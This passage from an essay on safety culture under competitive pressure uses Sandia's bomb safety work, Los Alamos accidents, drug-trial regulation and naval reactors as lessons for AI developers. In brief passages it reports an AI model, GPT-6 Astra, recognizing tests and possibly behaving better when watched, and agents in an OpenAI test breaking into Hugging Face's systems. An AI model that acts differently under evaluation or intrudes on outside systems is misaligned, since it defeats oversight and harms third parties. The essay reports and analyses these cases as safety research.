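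This is much closer to the engineering that Leveson and her colleagues recommend than to the routines of an aircraft carrier. It works even if the crew is careless. It is hard to think of an equivalent inside an AI model, because nobody knows anything about a model's behaviour as firmly as engineers know the melting point of a metal.

### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One broke apart when it hit the ground. The other came down under its parachute, much as it would have in an attack, and the accident damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. A single switch in the safe position kept the firing signal from reaching the explosive. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later pointed out that crews had sometimes flown with such switches armed because of shorted wires or human error.

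In January 1966 another B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosive in two of its four bombs went off on the ground, as it did in all four bombs in the Thule crash two years later. None of these six detonations caused a nuclear explosion, which is evidence for one-point safety. But they scattered plutonium, and the clean-up at Palomares alone removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation.

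The United States stopped flying armed bombers around the clock the day after the Thule crash. In the following 22 years, none of its weapons scattered plutonium in an accident, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). Much of that improvement probably came from ending the flights, which required no change in safety culture.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan argued that luck also explains part of the record. Safety rules and backup systems can look effective for years because the combination of faults that would defeat them has not yet occurred. Backups can also create new dangers. The Thule bomber was flying near the base partly to monitor its early-warning radar. If one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion there, American commanders might have mistaken it for the start of a Soviet attack. Sagan also thought that secrecy and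 blaming junior staff made it hard for organizations to learn from such episodes.

Some of the luck was in the weather. In September 1980 a B-52 with 12 nuclear missiles aboard caught fire at Grand Forks in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles. An expert later told a closed Senate hearing that the result could have been worse than Chernobyl if the wind had blown the other way.

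The Goldsboro bomb had four safety mechanisms so that it could survive the loss of three, which is a fair defense of the record. But one accident defeated three of them, so their failures were evidently related. Nobody knows how often crews flew with the last switch armed. If they did so on one flight in a hundred, the chance of disaster at Goldsboro was 10,000 times Walske's later limit.

Risk estimates can also be too high. Weaver describes an early official study of weapons loaded onto planes, which put the chance of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion at one in five per decade and treated an atomic bomb explosion as certain. Neither happened, but the record alone is not enough to tell whether the country was very lucky or the study overestimated the risk.

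### Peurifoy's campaign

Older weapons remained less safe than those with Sandia's new design until they were refitted or retired. Robert Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, read the accident reports and decided that the country had been lucky to avoid a disaster and could not count on staying lucky. He required the new design in every new weapon and began to press for changes to the old ones.

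Peurifoy first met resistance at his own laboratory, Sandia. Other managers objected that a refit would imply Sandia had been wrong about safety for years. They also said that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and they did not want to spend research money on bombs already in service. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, put the safety concerns in a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons programme. Peurifoy recalled that the letter caused an uproar in Washington because officials could no longer claim they had not been told.

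The armed forces had a more serious objection. A weapon has to work whenever a president orders its use and never at any other time, but every switch that prevents an accident could also fail in a war and leave the weapon a dud. Officers could see that risk at once, whereas the benefit was avoiding a disaster that probably would not have happened that year anyway.

Peurifoy's colleague Stan Spray showed burnt circuit boards at briefings to more than 5,000 people outside Sandia between 1975 and 1990. Spray remembered most listeners as receptive, but little happened afterwards. Peurifoy had more success with new weapons, because he and William Stevens, who ran Sandia's safety department, could refuse to sign the release of any that lacked the new devices. They had no such power over missiles the Air Force already owned.

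The breakthrough came partly by chance. Senator John Glenn visited Sandia in 1989, and Peurifoy got half an hour with him. Glenn took the matter to the Energy Secretary. The next spring, the Washington Post published a series of articles for which Peurifoy was an important source, and in June the Defense Secretary had the SRAM-A missile taken off the bombers on alert.

That December an expert panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell told the House Armed Services Committee that serious problems known for at least a decade had gone unattended. Money for improving the stockpile had gone first to new weapons. The panel recommended teams that would challenge weapon designs and could take unresolved disputes to the two responsible cabinet secretaries. Weaver reports that only half the weapons in the stockpile had the safer design in 1990, more than twenty years after Sandia's engineers first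 recommended it.

Sandia's safety engineers behaved proactively in Hudson's sense. They looked for faults before an accident caused a nuclear explosion, and kept looking even when nobody thanked them. The wider system was not proactive, because their warning did not reach the people who could act on it through routine channels. It took 16 years and the involvement of a senator and a newspaper to change a decision. The effort also depended heavily on one champion, Peurifoy, and Spray thought nothing would have happened without him.

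*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) gives an insider's account of the principles behind the work. One very calculative principle was that designers deserved no extra credit for making a weapon safer than the agreed limit required, because they should then compete on things like cost, size and weight. Another, which Hudson would have called generative, was that people who admitted a deficiency deserved a reward. Peurifoy received a poor performance rating in 1989, the year he briefed Glenn.

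### Accidents and stoppages inside the laboratories

The laboratories had less success with their own work. On 21 August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy bricks around a plutonium core at Los Alamos. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the plutonium and brought it closer to a chain reaction. He dropped one onto the core, and the burst of radiation killed him within a month.

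Nine months later, Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same core, using a screwdriver blade to keep a beryllium shell from closing over it. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Los Alamos kept doing such experiments by hand until this accident, then had people operate the equipment from a safe distance. The war was over before either accident, so a race for the bomb does not directly explain them, though wartime habits may have persisted.

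In July 2004 Peter Nanos, the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, halted work across the laboratory. Two classified computer disks seemed to be missing, and a laser had injured a student's eye that week. Much of the staff was back at work within a month, but some activities remained suspended until the following February. According to *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), by GAO, the congressional audit office, nobody could determine the full cost. The laboratory estimated $121 million, and the federal agency in charge gave an upper bound of $370 million.

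The two disks had never existed. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reports that an inventory sheet showed them as present, although nobody had carried out the inventory. An actual count might have settled the matter quickly. GAO later reported that teams found more than 3,400 safety and security issues during the shutdown, many of which must have existed while the laboratory was working normally. The halt shows that managers could stop almost all work, but they looked properly for these problems only after the disks were thought to be missing.

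A longer pause began in June 2013 at the Los Alamos plutonium facility, where staff had broken rules that keep pieces of plutonium far enough apart to prevent a chain reaction. Two years earlier, technicians had lined up several plutonium rods side by side to photograph them. Many of the laboratory's specialists in this hazard had left, and too few remained to check the work. The director stopped most operations there, and restarting them all took more than three years. Los Alamos had the authority to stop and enough money to survive the pause, but it had too few of the safety specialists it needed.

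That pause covered the laboratory's most obviously dangerous work, but the next serious accident came from packing waste, a job that looked routine. While the pause was in force, workers elsewhere at the laboratory packed a drum of radioactive waste with wheat-based cat litter instead of a mineral absorbent. The wheat reacted with nitrate salts in the waste, and in February 2014 the drum burst in an underground store in south-eastern New Mexico, exposing more than 20 workers to low levels of radiation. The store took in no more waste for almost three years.

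In 2012, the year before the plutonium pause, Energy Department assessors examined safety culture directly at several of its nuclear sites and projects. They combined a staff survey with interviews, focus groups and workplace observation, which partly answers Silbey's objection to surveys. But at Los Alamos they assessed a team planning a new research building, which the government later cancelled. Their assessment therefore provides little evidence about the culture among people who were handling plutonium or packing waste.

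### Plutonium pits in 2025 and 2026

Los Alamos is now under pressure to produce pits again. It completed the first one for a new warhead in October 2024 and is supposed to reach at least 30 a year. In 2025 the company that runs the laboratory began moving the plutonium facility to round-the-clock work. The Energy Secretary has since set a goal of 100 pits during the Trump administration, according to Defense Daily's *Energy Secretary*. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, accuse the government of cutting corners on safety to solve a problem that leading scientists say does not exist.

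More neutral evidence comes from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal body that inspects these sites and can advise the Energy Department but not give it orders. In October 2025 the Board warned the Energy Secretary that parts of the facility's latest safety analysis rest on assumptions that nobody can technically verify, some of which are not cautious enough (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2025).

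The worst case in the analysis is an earthquake followed by a fire. Without safeguards, a member of the public could receive an estimated 257 rem of radiation, about 400 times what an American typically receives in a year. The laboratory calculates that sprinklers, the building's walls and other protections would reduce this to about 7 rem, below the guideline of 25 rem. The actual dose could be three times that estimate and still meet the guideline.

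Whether that margin is enough depends on details such as which doors are open and how much furniture is in a room. The laboratory based its calculation on one arrangement of the building, although an earthquake could leave it in many others. Its analysts tried several other arrangements and found most of them less dangerous. The laboratory also assumed that sprinklers would shrink a fire, when analysts normally assume only that they stop it growing. The board's staff accepted that the protections were adequate taken together, but wanted better evidence for the assumptions.

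In 2010, the Energy Department committed to a simpler safeguard, strengthening the ventilation so that fans would keep pulling contaminated air through filters after an earthquake. It abandoned that plan in 2022 because the work would go far beyond the upgrades it intended to make. Other safety projects have run late, partly for lack of steady funding.

Smaller lapses have continued. In May 2026 workers blocked a ventilation duct without telling the operations centre, so nobody applied the restrictions this required. Staff discovered the mistake the next day and declared a violation. *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026) reports that a June fire in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium, was the fourth preventable one since 2023. Most of the gloveboxes lack the automatic fire suppression that the rules require.

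The people who check the work are also short of time. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) for the end of May put the federal field office at about 75% of its planned staff, with more departures expected, many of them from safety oversight. The staffing plan predates the current pace of work. If the current pace requires a fifth more people than planned, the office has less than two thirds of the staff it needs. Only one of the board's own five seats was filled by late October 2025, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025).

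The open reporting of a blocked duct is a good sign, but a fourth preventable fire suggests that lessons are not spreading well. On this evidence, the facility looks calculative on Hudson's ladder, with reactive habits, though this is not an official rating.

### How much of a race it was

Stevens says that Sandia treated the military's delivery dates as absolute requirements and, as far as he knew, never missed one. Its early leaders saw the weapons programme as the moral equivalent of war. Deadline pressure was therefore intense, but a laboratory can face strict deadlines without being in a race. Around 1950, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both trying to build a hydrogen bomb, either could plausibly fear that a delay would give the other a lasting lead. That fear was much less plausible in the 1970s, when each had thousands of warheads and one late weapon would have changed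 very little. Sandia developed its safer design closer to the 1970s than to 1950.

Sandia also had more slack than its deadlines suggest. Stevens describes roughly steady funding and staffing for decades after 1958, and engineers who expected to stay for life. A designer who expected to still be there when somebody found a fault in his old work had a good reason to be careful. Spray's group could spend years setting fire to components without having to justify itself by the next product launch, a freedom few AI researchers can expect.

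Laboratory directors could close a facility for months without losing customers to a faster competitor. Peurifoy could refuse to release a new weapon, but neither he nor Stevens could ground an old one.

The laboratories are therefore a weak counter-example to the claim that a racing organization cannot become generative. Their weapons have an excellent safety record, but the institutions that produced it were not generative and may not have been racing when they made their most important improvements. However, a determined group did proactive work inside a deadline-driven organization for two decades, which is a reason to doubt that commercial deadlines alone would prevent such work at an AI company.

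The case is also evidence that stability, slack and freedom to halt work do not guarantee a proactive or generative safety culture. Los Alamos has handled plutonium since the 1940s, its government owner can afford long stoppages, and its directors have ordered them. Even so, two colleagues died nine months apart in similar experiments, an inventory was never carried out, and the laboratory had a series of preventable fires.

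Peurifoy's opponents said the old weapons did not need refitting because new ones would replace them. That argument would be much stronger at an AI company, where a model may be obsolete within a year. But Peurifoy could insist that each replacement carry a safety design his colleagues had already tested to destruction. A developer replacing a troublesome model may have only a newer one, with faults nobody has had time to find.

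## Drug development as a counter-example

Like AI laboratories, drug companies work with products whose faults nobody has had time to find, and they have to test those products on people to learn their effects. They also compete for patents and markets. Yet new compounds rarely do serious harm to the healthy volunteers who take them first. If drug companies test unfamiliar products this safely while racing, at least one premise of the pessimistic argument needs revising.

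### How a compound reaches patients

A company first tests a compound on cells and animals to learn which doses cause harm. In the United States, it then sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application containing the results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first human trial. Under federal regulations, published online as the eCFR, the company must wait 30 days after the FDA receives the application before giving anyone the drug, unless the agency agrees sooner.

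Three phases follow, each exposing more people than the last. The figures come from FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research.

| Phase | Participants | Usual length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy | Several months | To find out how much of the drug people tolerate | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | To study side effects and refine the plan for phase 3 | About 33% |
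| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | To show whether the drug works and reveal less common side effects | 25 to 30% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column shows that only 6% or 7% of drugs get through all three phases. Human testing takes about 95 months on average, after about 31 months of earlier work, according to a report from HHS, the US health department.

That is expensive for the company, because a patent normally lasts 20 years from filing and companies usually file before human trials begin. US law restores some of the lost time, but a long trial can still take years off the period of exclusive sales. A delay may also let a rival reach the market first, though that isn't always a lasting disadvantage. Lipitor was the fifth drug of its kind on the American market and became the best-selling medicine in the world. So only some competing drug companies are racing in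 the sense used here.

A careful company also has some protection, because its rivals must go through the same steps. In terms of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, drug law sets a minimum level of precaution, so no company can lawfully win by going below it.

### Who can stop a trial

The FDA can order a clinical hold, which delays a trial or suspends one under way. No new participants may join, and those already taking the drug normally stop. The FDA can order a hold if participants face an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the company has supplied too little information to judge the risk. It can therefore stop a trial without first proving that the drug is dangerous.

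To restart a trial after a clinical hold, the company has to satisfy the FDA, which must reply within 30 days of receiving a complete response to the hold. If the reply is late, the company must keep waiting. OpenAI, by contrast, apparently decided for itself when to end its September pause. The FDA describes clinical holds as rare and says it usually offers comments instead. Holds could be rare because companies fear them and prepare well, or because the agency is reluctant to impose them.

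Companies also have a duty to stop trials. Under the eCFR, a company that decides its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk must end the trials concerned within five working days. The five days run from that decision, even if the first warning came much earlier.

Some large trials also have a data monitoring committee, a group of experts who review the results as they come in. In 1967 an advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health recommended such committees because people who design and run a trial may not judge its early results objectively. The committees are described as independent, but according to FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), the company running the trial appoints the members, and they only advise it. Most trials do not need a committee. Early trials generally don't have one, so the people who take a compound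 when least is known about it are among the least likely to have outsiders watching the results.

Regulators can also stop a whole field. In January 2003 the FDA learned that a second child in a French gene therapy trial had developed a leukaemia-like condition. *DNA as Therapeutics* recounts that the agency halted every American trial using the same broad technique, retroviral vectors in blood stem cells, and eased the ban in April. The halt meant that no American team could get ahead of another by continuing its trial. AI companies say they lack this assurance when they consider pausing alone.

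### What three unharmed people prove

Phase 1 trials start with very few people at each dose, so a dangerous dose can easily look safe. Under the 3+3 rule, common in cancer trials, doctors give a dose to three people. If none has a serious side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more people get the same dose, and the doctors increase it only if none of those three has a serious side effect. If two or more people at a dose have serious side effects, the doctors stop increasing it and usually return to a lower one.

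Suppose a dose seriously harms one person in three. Each participant has a 2/3 chance of escaping harm, so the chance that all three do is

(2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30%.

The trial can also move to a higher dose after one person is harmed. The chance that exactly one of the first three is harmed is 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/9, and the chance that the next three are all unharmed is again 8/27. Multiplying them gives another 13%. In total, there is a 43% chance that the doctors raise a dose that already harms a third of the people who take it.

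| Share of people the dose harms | Chance that the first three are all unharmed | Chance that the trial moves to a higher dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 97% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 73% | 91% |
| 1 in 3 | 30% | 43% |
| 1 in 2 | 13% | 17% |

If a dose harms none of the three people who take it, we can be 95% confident only that the risk of harm is below about 63%. Cancer doctors accept such weak evidence because their patients are seriously ill and the doctors are looking for the highest dose that most patients can tolerate. *Safety and outcome of children, adolescents and young adults* covers nine years of cancer trials at one centre, where about 8% of phase 1 enrolments led to side effects severe enough to limit the dose.

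The rule works reasonably well when harm increases gradually with the dose and appears before the next group starts. It offers much less protection if a drug suddenly becomes dangerous at a certain dose, or if the harm takes months to appear. Likewise, a developer that watches an AI agent do three risky jobs safely learns little about the fourth, and nothing about how the agent would behave with more access.

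Larger trials can detect rarer side effects, but some can still go undetected. If 3,000 people take a drug without a particular side effect, the risk could still be one in 1,000. A side effect that affects one person in 10,000 would not appear in about three out of four trials of that size.

### The record in phase 1

In 2015 Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues published the largest study of healthy volunteers up to that time. It covered 11,028 participants in 394 phase 1 trials that Pfizer ran between 2004 and 2011. The university's Penn Today reports that 34 volunteers, or 0.31%, had a serious adverse event, such as one that put them in hospital or threatened their lives. The investigators attributed 11 of these events to the drug, seven to study procedures and 16 to neither. Nobody died or suffered a lasting disability because of a drug.

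Newer figures are similar. *A Meta-Analysis of Adverse Events in the Phase I Clinical Trials*, a 2024 preprint, covers 65 trials at a commercial clinic in Leeds between 2016 and 2021. Of the 3,194 participants, nearly all were healthy, and 15 serious adverse events occurred. In *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies*, Jung, Braun and Wensing (2020) examined 12 Bayer trials with 496 men, 370 of whom received a drug and the rest a placebo. They found no serious adverse events caused by the drugs, but acknowledge that the trials had too few people to reveal rare side effects.

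All three datasets come from companies with experienced staff, so they may not represent small firms or clinics. Many people also volunteer repeatedly. Pfizer's total of 11,028 participants included only 4,620 different people. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy-Volunteer Research through a Model-Organism Framework* warns that researchers know little about the risks of taking part in one trial after another.

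The absence of deaths at Pfizer rules out only a death rate above about one in 3,700. More than 100,000 healthy people join such trials each year, so the study alone is consistent with 27 deaths a year. The true number is almost certainly far lower, because deaths of healthy volunteers are rare enough to make international news.

### Three disasters

Jesse Gelsinger had a mild form of a genetic disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Diet and drugs kept it under control. In 1999, at 18, he joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania that could not have helped him much. He died four days after treatment of an immune reaction to the virus carrying the new gene.

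The trial had six groups of three or four people, each given a higher dose than the last. Gelsinger was in the highest-dose group, and *Gene therapy for urea cycle defects* notes that another participant survived the same dose. According to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*, two monkeys had developed a similar pattern of fatal liver damage before the trial.

An FDA inspection found that the researchers had enrolled ineligible patients, failed to report important safety information and failed to obtain proper consent, as *Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy* recounts. Critics also pointed to the researchers' financial interest in a good result. In early 2000 the FDA halted the institute's human trials and began requiring gene therapy researchers to submit plans for monitoring their trials.

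In the second disaster, the researchers followed the rules. On 13 March 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London received TGN1412, an antibody designed to stimulate the immune system. Their dose was about one five-hundredth of an amount that had seemed safe in monkeys. The staff dosed them roughly ten minutes apart, and all six suffered multiple organ failure. They survived, some with lasting injuries.

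The immunologist Gordon Duff led the British government's inquiry. Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that the animal and laboratory tests met the regulations but "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans". Government scientists later reproduced the reaction in human cells, so a better test was possible. Duff's group recommended giving a drug of this kind to one person first and then waiting, according to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*, and a wait of a few hours would have spared five of the six men.

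In the third case, a contractor called Biotrial tested BIA 10-2474, a drug for pain and anxiety from the Portuguese company Bial, in Rennes, France. Volunteers took single doses of up to 100 mg without serious trouble. In January 2016 six men began taking 50 mg every day. After five or six days several had severe brain injuries, and one died. The 84 other people who had taken the drug were apparently unharmed, but none had taken that much for that long.

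The previous group had taken 20 mg a day, so the last step multiplied the dose by 2.5. Jung and colleagues report steps of up to that size in Bayer's trials, which had ended well, so someone at Biotrial could reasonably have called the step normal. But *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* describes deaths, weakness and loss of coordination in animals given the drug, which were reasons to take smaller steps.

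The first man went to hospital on the evening of 10 January, and the next morning staff gave the other volunteers another dose. In its most damaging finding, France's social affairs inspectorate concluded that Biotrial should first have found out how ill he was. It also criticized the company for not properly informing the other volunteers and for taking days to alert the regulator. Staff could have delayed the morning dose without anyone's permission.

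Other companies then halted trials of drugs that act on the same enzyme. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that after nearly 18 months, the American and European regulators blamed a toxic effect specific to BIA 10-2474. The other trials could have continued, but nobody could have known that in January 2016.

Regulators learned from each disaster, but mostly about the kind that had just happened, a pattern Hudson would call reactive. European guidance issued in 2007, after TGN1412, focused on the first single dose. Repeated doses later harmed the volunteers in Rennes, and in 2017 the regulators extended the guidance to cover repeated dosing.

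### The COVID-19 vaccines

The race for a COVID-19 vaccine, the fastest large drug race of recent times, tested whether a company can save time without giving up safety. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March 2020, nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. The FDA authorized it for emergency use on 18 December, after nine months of human testing instead of the usual several years.

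Much of the time was saved by overlapping steps. Companies usually wait for one trial's results before paying for the next, and build up production only when a product looks likely to succeed. In 2020 they planned and began later trials while earlier ones were still running, and manufactured doses before knowing whether the vaccines worked. Regulators examined results as they arrived. Governments bore much of the financial risk, and some of the money was wasted. Australia had ordered 51 million doses of a University of Queensland vaccine that its developers abandoned because it caused false positive HIV tests in recipients.

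The companies did not save time by testing fewer people. Moderna's phase 3 trial had about 30,000 participants, ten times the upper end of the usual range. But the companies had advantages that other developers cannot count on. Scientists had worked for years on related viruses and on the technology behind the vaccine, and infections were so common that the trials quickly had enough cases to compare.

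Follow-up was shorter, however. The FDA asked for at least two months of follow-up for half the participants, and enrolling more people does not make an effect that takes a year to appear show up sooner. The trials also missed very rare effects. In April 2021 American health agencies recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases of a dangerous clotting disorder among nearly seven million recipients. About 22,000 people had received the vaccine in its main trial, enough to rule out only risks above roughly one in 7,000.

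Some companies in the race also paused their trials while their rivals continued. AstraZeneca paused its trials in September 2020 after one participant developed an unexplained neurological illness. British trials resumed within a week, but the American one stayed paused for almost seven weeks. Johnson & Johnson paused for 11 days in October over another unexplained illness. Pfizer and Moderna kept going and reached the American market first. AstraZeneca never obtained US authorization, though the pause was only one of its difficulties.

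These are better examples of halting in a race than most of the AI halts of 2026, because one unexplained case was enough to cause a halt and the rivals were plainly not slowing down. But the companies weren't acting on culture alone. Regulators and safety committees were watching, and a company that ignored a sick participant would have risked its authorization.

An AI developer could overlap its work in the same way, for example by building monitoring for a model while the model is still in training. Saving time this way is legitimate only if nobody uses the product before the test results are known. Vaccine companies stored their early doses until regulators allowed their use. A developer that uses a new model internally while safety tests continue is already exposing people to it.

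### What carries over to AI

Drug development is good evidence that safe work doesn't need a stable technology. Each new compound has unknown effects, yet serious harm in phase 1 trials is rare. The trial process changes much less than the compounds do, and an AI laboratory could similarly keep its protective routines while its models change.

Drug development is weaker evidence that a racing company can become proactive or generative. A company can wait 30 days, increase doses in steps and fill in every form while remaining calculative. The law gives drug companies some of their slack and freedom to halt, including through the stricter American rules that followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. In the Pennsylvania and Rennes trials, important warnings did not reach the people who needed them or did not change the next decision.

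Two features of drug development could carry over to AI fairly directly. The first is staged exposure. A developer could let a small group use a new agent with few permissions, and widen access only after the agent met a standard set in advance. The second is an outside body that can stop the work and must agree before it restarts. Neither requires anyone to understand how a model works internally, just as the FDA can put a trial on hold without knowing exactly how the compound works.

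Other features of drug development fit AI badly. A compound in phase 3 is the same molecule that volunteers took in phase 1, whereas developers keep adjusting a model and connecting it to new tools. A company can raise a dose from 20 to 50 mg, but no single quantity measures people's exposure to an AI model. A model that can recognize a test, as GPT-6 Astra often could, might also behave better during the test than in ordinary use, which a drug cannot do.

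The most important difference between drug trials and AI tests is who can get hurt. The Rennes trial harmed men who had volunteered, and the drug could not spread from them to anyone else. When doctors dose only one person, only that person can be hurt immediately. In OpenAI's test, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had not volunteered. A trial with one user limits harm in this way only if the agent cannot reach anyone else, so the developer needs reliable containment before it can apply the logic of phase 1.

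## Naval reactors, Apollo and low-cost spacecraft

Drug companies are cautious in large part because the law requires it. The US Navy's nuclear submarine programme and Apollo had to supply most of their own caution while building new machines against a deadline and a Soviet rival. NASA's low-cost robotic spacecraft projects of the 1990s also had tight deadlines, but no significant rival.

### A submarine reactor by January 1955

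In 1946 the United States had three reactors making material for weapons and five small research reactors, according to the Naval Submarine League. None produced useful power. *SSN-571 Nautilus* recounts that in 1948 Admiral Earle Mills, citing Soviet advances in submarines, pressed the Atomic Energy Commission to develop nuclear propulsion. He put Captain Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineer, in charge of the work.

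Rickover wanted a nuclear submarine at sea by 1 January 1955. The Naval Reactors Historical Association's *USS Nautilus (SSN 571)* explains that his staff worked backward from that date and decided they needed a working prototype on land by May 1952. The prototype started its first chain reaction 11 months late, in March 1953. By then the shipyard had been building the submarine for nine months. The Nautilus went to sea on 17 January 1955, 16 days after Rickover's target.

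Building the submarine before the prototype had run risked money, but the engineers tested the reactor itself carefully. Hewlett and Duncan (1974), in *Nuclear Navy*, describe how the safety circuits repeatedly shut the reactor down during the first start-up. Each time, the engineers stopped to find out whether the fault was real. Most were false alarms from the instruments, and the engineers later cut the number of shutdown circuits by three-quarters. They then raised the power 5% at a time and analysed the whole plant after each step.

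Rickover was bolder in June 1953. The physicists needed a reactor run of only 24 hours, but he ordered 100, long enough for the crew to plot an imaginary voyage to Ireland. After about 60 hours, a coolant pump began making strange noises and some of the nuclear instruments became erratic. Rickover refused every request to stop. Hewlett and Duncan defend him, arguing that those who wanted to stop were worried about the steam machinery and that the reactor was in no danger. But operators rely on the nuclear instruments to know whether a reactor is in danger, so with some of them erratic, safety depended heavily on Rickover's judgment.

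Something similar happened when the Nautilus first left its dock. A gear started making a loud noise, and the captain would normally have turned back. But press boats were watching, and Rickover did not want to end the trial unless he had to. The crew found a loose locking pin and replaced it within minutes. Both decisions turned out well, but that does not show they were safe, since 24 shuttle launches also succeeded before the Challenger accident.

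### How Naval Reactors works

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board credited Rickover's organization, now called Naval Reactors, with keeping authority over technical requirements separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. That separation hardly existed in 1953, when Rickover both set the deadline and decided whether the reactor could keep running. By 2003 his successors had made the separation a rule. In *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, Bowman told Congress that his staff first worked out which solutions were technically acceptable, and only then chose among them by cost and schedule. If they needed more time or money, they asked for it.

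Several other practices support this rule:

- **Selection and training.** The director interviews every officer and headquarters engineer before hiring them. New engineers spend six months on a graduate-level course, and the senior managers who reported to Bowman had more than 25 years' experience on average. An engineer who designs a part may be responsible for it years later.
- **Direct reporting.** About 50 people reported directly to Bowman. NASA (2003), which studied the organization for ideas, found that heads of field offices wrote to him every two weeks. If nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to look for the objections themselves.
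- **Conservative design.** The reactors have spare components and leave the crew time to respond to a fault. They also regulate themselves. When the cooling water heats up it becomes less dense and sustains the chain reaction less well, so the power falls.
- **Payment.** The main contractors receive a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they have no bonus to lose by reporting a problem that causes a delay.

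These accounts come from the director of Naval Reactors and from a NASA team whose description the organization checked before publication, so they are probably too favorable. An AI laboratory could adopt the letters and the search for objections in a week, but it would find it much harder to hire engineers with 25 years' experience of the same product.

### When Naval Reactors earned its record

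By 2003 Naval Reactors had put 27 reactor designs into 210 ships and accumulated 5,400 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. Very little of that experience came from the early years. Only 27 submarines and three surface ships were in operation in 1962, when Hewlett and Duncan's history ends. Even if those 30 ships had averaged two reactors each and five years of service, they would have contributed only 300 reactor-years, less than 6% of the total.

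The calculation used for the shuttle shows that 300 reactor-years without an accident rule out only accident rates above one in 100 per reactor-year. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one accident a year. The full 5,400 reactor-years lower the limit to one in 1,800. The accident-free record is therefore weak evidence of how safe the programme was while its technology was new.

Naval Reactors also chose to make its technology more stable. The Navy's second nuclear submarine, the Seawolf, had a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. After leaks and other trouble, Rickover had it replaced with a water-cooled reactor like the one in the Nautilus, and later American submarines also used water-cooled reactors.

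The Soviet Navy, which was trying to catch up, did much worse with water-cooled reactors. In July 1961 a reactor aboard the submarine K-19 lost its coolant, and the designers had not installed a backup cooling system. Sailors improvised one, and eight of them died of radiation exposure within weeks. The contrast suggests that how an organization works matters even when the technology and the rivalry are much the same, though a single comparison cannot isolate the cause. The Americans may also have found caution easier because they were ahead.

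### Thresher and SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause. Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. Spray then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost the power it needed to climb. Ice probably blocked the air system that should have emptied its ballast tanks. Naval Reactors can truthfully say that this was not a reactor accident, but the reactor's shutdown probably contributed to the deaths.

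Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the suspect kind. During its last shipyard visit, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the understanding that the tests must not delay the ship. Thresher went to sea even though 14% of the tested joints were substandard, which implied that it had more than 400 bad joints in total.

The Navy immediately restricted how deep its submarines could dive, and within two months it set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover from flooding. Inspectors certify a submarine based on records such as test results and signed welding forms, and they don't count work that has no record, even if it was done well. One office sets the technical requirements and decides on exceptions, another manages cost and schedule, and a third audits the work. A manager whose submarine is late therefore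 cannot waive a requirement to make up time.

The United States lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. According to Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired SUBSAFE's oversight committee, no certified submarine sank in the programme's first 50 years. The Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because only three of the 16 losses came after the Second World War. But even at the postwar rate of about one every six years, the Navy would have lost eight submarines in 50 years instead of one. Better designs probably explain part of the improvement.

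In the mid-1980s auditors found faults in certified work, and a review concluded that past success had made people complacent. Some had begun to treat mandatory requirements as goals. The Navy tightened the programme without waiting to lose another submarine, which was proactive in Hudson's sense. But SUBSAFE began as a reaction to 129 deaths, and its reliance on signed forms is highly calculative.

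### The Apollo fire

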